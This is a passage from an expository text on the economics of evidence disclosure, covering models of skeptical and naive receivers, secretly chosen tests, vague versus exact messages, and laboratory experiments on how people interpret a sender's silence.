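With a cost of 0.3 × (1 − w²), the familiar pattern returns, and sellers with values below 1/3 stay silent while the others reveal theirs. The square-root cost gives a different result because it rises ever more steeply as the lower limit approaches 1, so the best sellers save a lot by being slightly vague.

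### Evidence gathered in secret

All these senders receive their evidence by chance, but a sender may also choose what to find out. Escudé studies a sender who can secretly run any test of whether a claim is true, at no cost. The messages he can then send depend only on how likely he thinks the claim is to be true. The receiver sees neither the test nor its result, and knows only which messages each belief allows.

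Suppose the sender and receiver both initially give the fact probability 1/4, and the sender can either stay silent or prove that the probability is at least 0.5. His payoff is 0 if the receiver's belief is below 0.4, 1 if it is from 0.4 up to 0.8, and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If she could watch him choose the test, he would pick one that leads her to a belief of either 0 or 0.8. Her belief would be 0.8 with probability 5/16, so his average payoff would be about 0.94.

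This plan fails if he chooses the test in secret. If she took his proof to justify a belief of 0.8, he would switch to a test whose good result justifies a belief of only 0.5, because he would get that result half the time. He can't go lower, since he can't send the message with a belief below 0.5. She therefore reads the proof as exactly 0.5, and his average payoff is 0.5.

Escudé proves that this reasoning applies whenever the sender can prove news that, even when read as skeptically as possible, gives him a higher payoff than the initial belief does. In every equilibrium, the receiver then responds to each message the sender uses by adopting the lowest belief it allows, and the sender reveals everything he has learned. The receiver is skeptical here because the sender is free to worsen the meaning of his own messages.

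This changes how the receiver interprets silence in a setting like Dye's. Suppose the sender can prove any belief except the initial one, and his payoff equals the receiver's belief. If silence were worth more than 0, he could secretly learn the whole truth, prove it when it was good and stay silent when it was bad. His average payoff would then exceed the initial belief, which is impossible in equilibrium because the receiver is right on average. So silence is worth 0. The cutoff of 1/3 in the uniform example relies on some senders having no signal through no choice of their own.

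Escudé also shows which changes in the available messages can never hurt the sender, whatever his payoffs and the initial belief. As long as he can prove news better than the initial belief, these are exactly the changes after which every belief that was the lowest in some message is still the lowest in some message. Adding "between 0.5 and 0.7" to "at least 0.5" leaves the set of lowest beliefs, and therefore his payoff, unchanged. Adding "at least 0.9" puts 0.9 in the set. In the example, the sender then chooses a test that leads to a belief of 0 or 0.9, and his payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

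Being able to prove more can hurt a sender who starts without any such proof. Suppose the initial belief is 1/2, the payoffs are 0, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 3, and he can prove nothing. He learns nothing, the receiver keeps her belief, and he gets 2. Now let him prove when the probability is at least 0.9. If silence still brought 2, he would secretly run a test that might let him prove 0.9, and stay silent if it failed. The receiver therefore takes silence to mean that the probability is 0, and he has to run a test that succeeds with probability 5/9. His average payoff falls to 5/3.

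Some of a sender's research may also be public. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender first runs a public experiment and may then run more in private, showing only the outcomes he chooses. The receiver can't tell how many private experiments he ran, so she may suspect him of hiding some outcomes.

The receiver gets the most information under a very restrictive rule of proof. Escudé finds that the sender learns and reveals the whole truth if he can prove that the fact is certainly true but can prove nothing weaker. With the initial belief of 1/4 and the original payoffs, he runs a fully informative test and gets an average payoff of 0.75. If he could also prove "at least 0.9", he would choose a test that raises the belief only to 0.9, which would give him a higher payoff and leave the receiver less certain.

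## Whether real receivers are skeptical: the experiments

The proofs so far assume that the receiver considers which senders would choose each message. Economists call a receiver naive if she instead takes statements at face value. When signals are uniform on [0,1], a naive receiver who hears "at least 0.4" estimates the signal at 0.7, the average of the signals the statement allows. If the sender says nothing, she estimates it at 0.5.

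Suppose everyone knows that the sender has a signal, but half the receivers are naive and he can't tell which. He may name any interval that contains his signal, and he wants the average belief to be as high as possible. If his signal is 0.4 and he discloses it exactly, the average belief is 0.4. If he says "at least 0.4", skeptical receivers still believe it is 0.4 but naive ones believe it is 0.7, so the average rises to 0.55. Every sender with a signal below 1 gains from vagueness in the same way.

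Skeptical receivers still learn the truth. If senders with different signals shared a message, the one with the highest signal would do better to name his own signal as the minimum, because this would raise the belief of both kinds of receiver.

The outcome is different if the sender can only disclose the exact value or stay silent. Naive receivers value silence at 1/2 and skeptical ones at half the cutoff t, so if half the receivers are naive, t = 1/4 + t/4 and the cutoff is 1/3. The cutoff is also 1/3 when all receivers are skeptical and the sender has a signal with probability 3/4. Someone who sees senders hide everything below 1/3 therefore can't tell whether some receivers are naive or senders are sometimes uninformed. Allowing vague messages separates the two explanations, because the cutoff stays at 1/3 if all receivers are skeptical, but every sender discloses something if half are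 naive.

| Half the receivers are naive | Exact disclosure or silence | Any interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of senders who disclose something | 2/3 | all |
| Average squared error, skeptical receivers | 0.003 | 0 |
| Average squared error, naive receivers | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| Average squared error, all receivers | 0.022 | 0.042 |

Vague messages thus help skeptical receivers slightly and hurt naive ones a good deal, a trade-off Hagenbach and Koessler described in 2017. In *Spin Doctors* (2021), Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann adapted the 2017 model to six equally likely signals and proved that receivers as a whole make smaller errors when senders must be exact, whatever the share of naive ones. If the sender could name any set, he could say "0.4, or at least 0.99", and a naive receiver would estimate the value at more than 0.99. Deversi and colleagues allow only intervals because people rarely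 make such statements and would probably find them suspicious.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between senders can replace skepticism if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a second sender also knows that the signal is 0.4 but wants the receiver's belief to be low. He says "at most 0.4", the first sender says "at least 0.4", and a naive receiver who believes both learns the exact signal. If both senders want a high belief, they both say "at least 0.4" and she still believes 0.7. Opposed senders also reveal everything if they can only disclose the exact signal or stay silent. A naive receiver believes 0.5 after silence, so one sender discloses every signal above 0.5 and the other discloses every signal below it.

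### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested only how people interpret silence, leaving out vague messages to keep the game simple. They recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory and had them play 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the sender, who reported it or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the number, and the sender earned more the higher the guess was. In theory, senders disclose every number from 2 up, and receivers take silence to mean 1.

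Senders reported about 95% of fours and fives and more than 80% of threes, but only 45% of twos and 11% of ones. When receivers got no feedback and kept the same role throughout, they guessed 2.24 on average after silence, while the unreported numbers averaged 1.73. A sender with a two therefore did better to hide it. Receivers were still far from naive, since someone who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3. A fully skeptical guess of 1 would have been too low on average.

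Jin and colleagues asked the participants afterwards what they thought the other side had done. Senders predicted the average guess after silence almost exactly, at 2.27. Receivers knew that senders hid ones, but they thought senders had reported only 27% of twos, when the true figure was 42%. They therefore put too much weight on twos and threes when a sender stayed silent.

Higher stakes made little difference. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers' guesses after silence still missed the best guess by 14% of the range, compared with 16% before. With 84 other participants and numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.42 on average after silence, while the numbers senders withheld averaged 2.62.

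### Exact against vague language

Deversi and colleagues compared precise and flexible language by assigning 158 people in Munich to one of two treatments. Participants played 15 rounds with numbers from 0 to 5. In the precise treatment, senders could disclose the exact number or stay silent. In the flexible treatment, they could also name any interval containing it, so a sender with a 2 could say "between 2 and 5".

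Senders disclosed something more often when they could send vague messages, 75% of the time in the flexible treatment compared with 52% in the precise one. With flexible language, senders with a number from 2 to 5 most often named an interval from their own number to 5, as the theory of naive receivers predicts. Senders with a 1 most often said nothing. With precise language, senders almost never disclosed a 0 or a 1, but disclosed 40% of twos and more than 80% of higher numbers. These results fit the theory of naive receivers better than the claim that vague messages leave the outcome unchanged.

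To compare receivers' guesses across messages, Deversi and colleagues measured how far up the allowed range each guess lay, so that 0 is the fully skeptical reading and 0.5 is the face-value reading. In the flexible treatment, guesses after vague messages and silence clustered at 0 and 0.5. They averaged 0.25, as expected if half the receivers were naive. The true numbers averaged 0.13, because some senders used wider intervals than the theory predicts. In the precise treatment, guesses after silence averaged 0.33 and the true numbers averaged 0.25.

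It is less certain that flexible language left receivers worse informed. Their average error was 0.06 points smaller with precise language, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference grew to 0.16 points and became statistically significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 828 of 1,185 games in which the sender had followed the theory. They chose this restriction after seeing the data, because a few senders had made the costly mistake of hiding a 5 and 11 of the 12 cases happened to fall in the precise treatment.

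Naive receivers' errors were 0.25 points smaller with precise language, while skeptical receivers did slightly but not significantly worse. However, the definition of naive was loose, covering the 43% of receivers who guessed the exact midpoint in at least 15% of the rounds without exact disclosure.

Two other experiments bear on the richness of messages. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet describe one by King and Wallin (1991) in which sellers could disclose certain sets of values. Sellers disclosed less fully when they had more options and buyers didn't know what the options were. In an experiment by Li and Schipper (2020), senders could name any set that contained the true number, as in the rich message space. Deversi and colleagues say that these senders used vagueness much as senders did in their own experiment, and that senders and receivers both reasoned several steps ahead on average.

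### Cards and masquerading cycles

All these senders wanted a high guess, so the skeptical reading was always the lowest number. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet studied less obvious cases with their two-card games, in which the sender could show both cards, one or neither. The receiver chose one of three actions and scored 3 points if it matched the cards. They varied which hand each sender wanted the receiver to mistake theirs for. They ran 21 sessions with 354 people, mostly science students near Paris, who played 3,690 games and learned the result after each one.

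Senders understood their incentives very well. Those who wanted the receiver to know their cards showed both about 95% of the time, and the others did so only 5% of the time. Receivers almost never chose an action that the visible cards ruled out. How well they did otherwise depended on whether the senders' wishes formed a masquerading cycle:

| What the sender shows | Correct choices, no cycle | Correct choices, cycle | Guessing at random among the possible hands |
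|---|---|---|---|
| One card | 76% | 54% | 50% |
| No cards | 58% | 44% | 33% |

When only one of the three hands gave a sender a reason to hide, receivers chose correctly 96% of the time. When two hands gave a reason to hide, receivers chose correctly after silence only half the time, even though they took the skeptical action about two-thirds of the time. Some senders stayed silent with better cards than a skeptical receiver would assume.

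The most awkward result for the theory comes from the game in which only senders with the two matching hands want to be mistaken for each other. Full disclosure is an equilibrium there if receivers are skeptical and take silence to mean mixed cards, but only 8% of their choices after silence reflected that reading. This is understandable, since a sender with mixed cards has good reason to show them.

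The experiment is evidence about how people read partial disclosure, but it can't show what happens when vague messages become available, because every session used the same message space.

### Why receivers are not skeptical enough

To read silence correctly, a receiver has to imagine a sender with each possible number, work out which of them would have spoken, and average the numbers of the rest. Psychologists and economists call this contingent reasoning, and many people find it hard. The sender's task is easier because he knows his own number and only has to predict the receiver's guess. Jin and colleagues found that many people who were shrewd as senders were naive as receivers.

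Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tried to make this reasoning easier. They had 120 students at the University of Maryland play 50 rounds without feedback. Half played a game much like that of Jin and colleagues. The other half played a game in which the sender had two independent numbers and could disclose both, one or neither. A receiver who sees a 4 next to a blank has a strong hint that the hidden number is lower, because a sender who shows a 4 would presumably have shown a second 4 too.

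Senders acted as if the hint would work, disclosing 51% of twos when they had two numbers and 29% when they had one. They also predicted that receivers would guess more skeptically with two numbers. But the receivers hardly changed their guesses or beliefs. In both games, receivers guessed about 3 for a hidden number, the average of the numbers from 1 to 5. A sender who disclosed a 2 therefore gave up about a point compared with hiding it.

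These receivers were also considerably more naive than the receivers in Jin and colleagues' nearly identical game, who guessed 2.24, so the share of naive receivers estimated in one laboratory may not apply in another.

Some receivers may prefer not to reach the skeptical conclusion. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) had 464 people in Berlin play ten games with interval messages and no feedback. Each game used a secret number from 1 to 5. In some treatments the number was the receiver's own rank in an intelligence test, with 1 the best, and in others it had no meaning. Senders saw it only as a "secret number", so they had no reason to flatter anyone.

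Half the senders earned more from a high guess, so the skeptical reading of "1 to 3" was 1. The other half earned more from a low guess, which made the skeptical reading 3. For a receiver thinking about her own rank, the first is flattering and the second is unwelcome. Hagenbach and Saucet scored each reading of a vague message from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully skeptical and 0.5 is the middle of the range:

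| | Number without meaning | Receiver's own rank |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical reading is the lowest number | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Skeptical reading is the highest number | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Receivers were significantly less skeptical when skepticism meant accepting a poor rank, and in that case they did no better on average than someone who always picked the middle. They were slightly more skeptical when skepticism was flattering, but that difference was not statistically significant. The drop in skepticism was largest when the skeptical reading was a rank of 4 or 5. Hagenbach and Saucet had measured receivers' opinions of themselves beforehand, which let them rule out overconfidence as the only explanation for the drop. Receivers who did better on the intelligence test were more skeptical in general.

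An exact message can still mislead. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to report their information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders made it needlessly complex more than half the time and profited from receivers' systematic mistakes. Only one signal is consistent with such a report, so in theory a skeptical receiver has nothing to infer, but in practice the report can have the same effect as a vague one.

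### Selected evidence and public news

When Milgrom's salesman has more test results than his buyer can take in, he reports the best ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Their senders saw N noisy signals about a number and could show receivers at most K of them. K was 1 or 3, and N was either K, 10 or 50, for six treatments. Senders and receivers both knew N and K.

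When senders had only as many signals as they could show (N = K), they often hid bad ones. When they had many more to choose from, they usually showed K signals and picked the best ones. Receivers partly allowed for this selection, and they were less impressed by the same evidence when the sender had more signals to choose from. They were still too optimistic in every treatment, and their errors about selected evidence were about as large as their errors about missing evidence. Selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. A rule requiring senders to show exactly K signals would do little when N is large, since senders usually show that many already.

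A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, would not show good signals when they knew that the number was low. These senders made messages more informative than the theory predicts, especially when N was large. In most earlier disclosure experiments, by contrast, senders revealed too little.

Outside news can also lead receivers to judge silence less harshly. In the earlier example, half the receivers are naive and the cutoff is 1/3. If a reviewer gives the product a good verdict with probability equal to its quality, then after a good verdict naive receivers value silence at 2/3 and the cutoff rises to 1/2. A seller with quality 0.4, who would have proved it without the review, now stays silent. After a bad verdict, the cutoff falls to about 0.22. On average, receivers in this example are still better informed than they would be without the review.

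Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, study the same mechanism with partially naive receivers and confirm it in the laboratory. As the public signal became more favorable, senders disclosed less and receivers' guesses after silence rose towards the signal. They find that the signal can reduce disclosure so much that receivers know less than they would without it. The loss is largest when the signal is moderately accurate, because it is then good enough to change beliefs but too noisy to replace what the sender would have revealed.

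### Uninformed senders and cheap talk

In all the experiments described so far, except perhaps the older market ones, everyone knew that the sender had evidence. Threshold disclosure by a sender who may have no evidence has been studied less. King and Wallin, in another 1991 experiment, and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) both found that disclosure was less complete when sellers were less likely to have information. Dickhaut and colleagues also allowed partly informative messages, so their design comes closest to the combination that Kartik and colleagues discuss in their footnote. But buyers in both experiments bid against each other in auctions, and Jin and colleagues point out that bidding can introduce its own biases.

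The claim that cheap talk has no influence also fits people's actual behavior poorly. Farina and colleagues note that in cheap-talk experiments senders typically reveal more than theory predicts and receivers trust them too much. Cai and Wang (2006) attribute this to a dislike of lying. Staying silent isn't lying, which may be why people who hesitate to say something false are often willing to hide a bad number.

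### Does experience restore skepticism?

Feedback helps if it is immediate and concerns the receiver's own guess. Jin and colleagues told some participants the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds these receivers guessed 1.50 after silence, almost the same as the true average of 1.46. Those without feedback in fixed roles still guessed 2.18, against a true average of 1.59. On the scale that Deversi and colleagues use, where 0 is fully skeptical and 0.5 is face value, the guesses changed as follows:

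| Experiment | Feedback | First third of rounds | Last third of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, silence only | none | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Jin and colleagues, silence only | every round | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Deversi and colleagues, precise language | every round | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Deversi and colleagues, flexible language | every round | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Receivers learned mostly from feedback on their own mistakes. When Jin and colleagues told them they had guessed too high, they guessed lower the next time a sender reported nothing. Participants who had played without feedback did not guess lower after seeing how often senders in their session had reported each number. Their average guess when a sender reported nothing went from 2.13 to 2.17. Playing both roles without feedback didn't help much either.

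Even with feedback, senders didn't disclose everything. They still hid a third of their twos in rounds 41 to 45, although Jin and colleagues say behavior had converged to the unraveling equilibrium by then. In the experiment by Deversi and colleagues, receivers still overestimated the numbers in the last five rounds, but they had played only 15 rounds. They seem to have learned a little faster with flexible language, perhaps because they had more chances to be fooled, but the difference was not statistically significant.

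Experiments in which several buyers bid for a seller's goods, beginning with Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), found nearly full disclosure after enough repetition. One skeptical buyer can't set the price in such a market, so Deversi and colleagues warn that the bidding may explain part of the result.

Outside the laboratory, whether buyers get this kind of feedback depends on the product. Jin and colleagues suggest that buyers can soon learn what a seller's silence means about whether a cereal is crunchy or a T-shirt keeps its color. Buyers are less likely to learn what it means about the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, or about houses and cars, which they buy too rarely to correct their mistakes.
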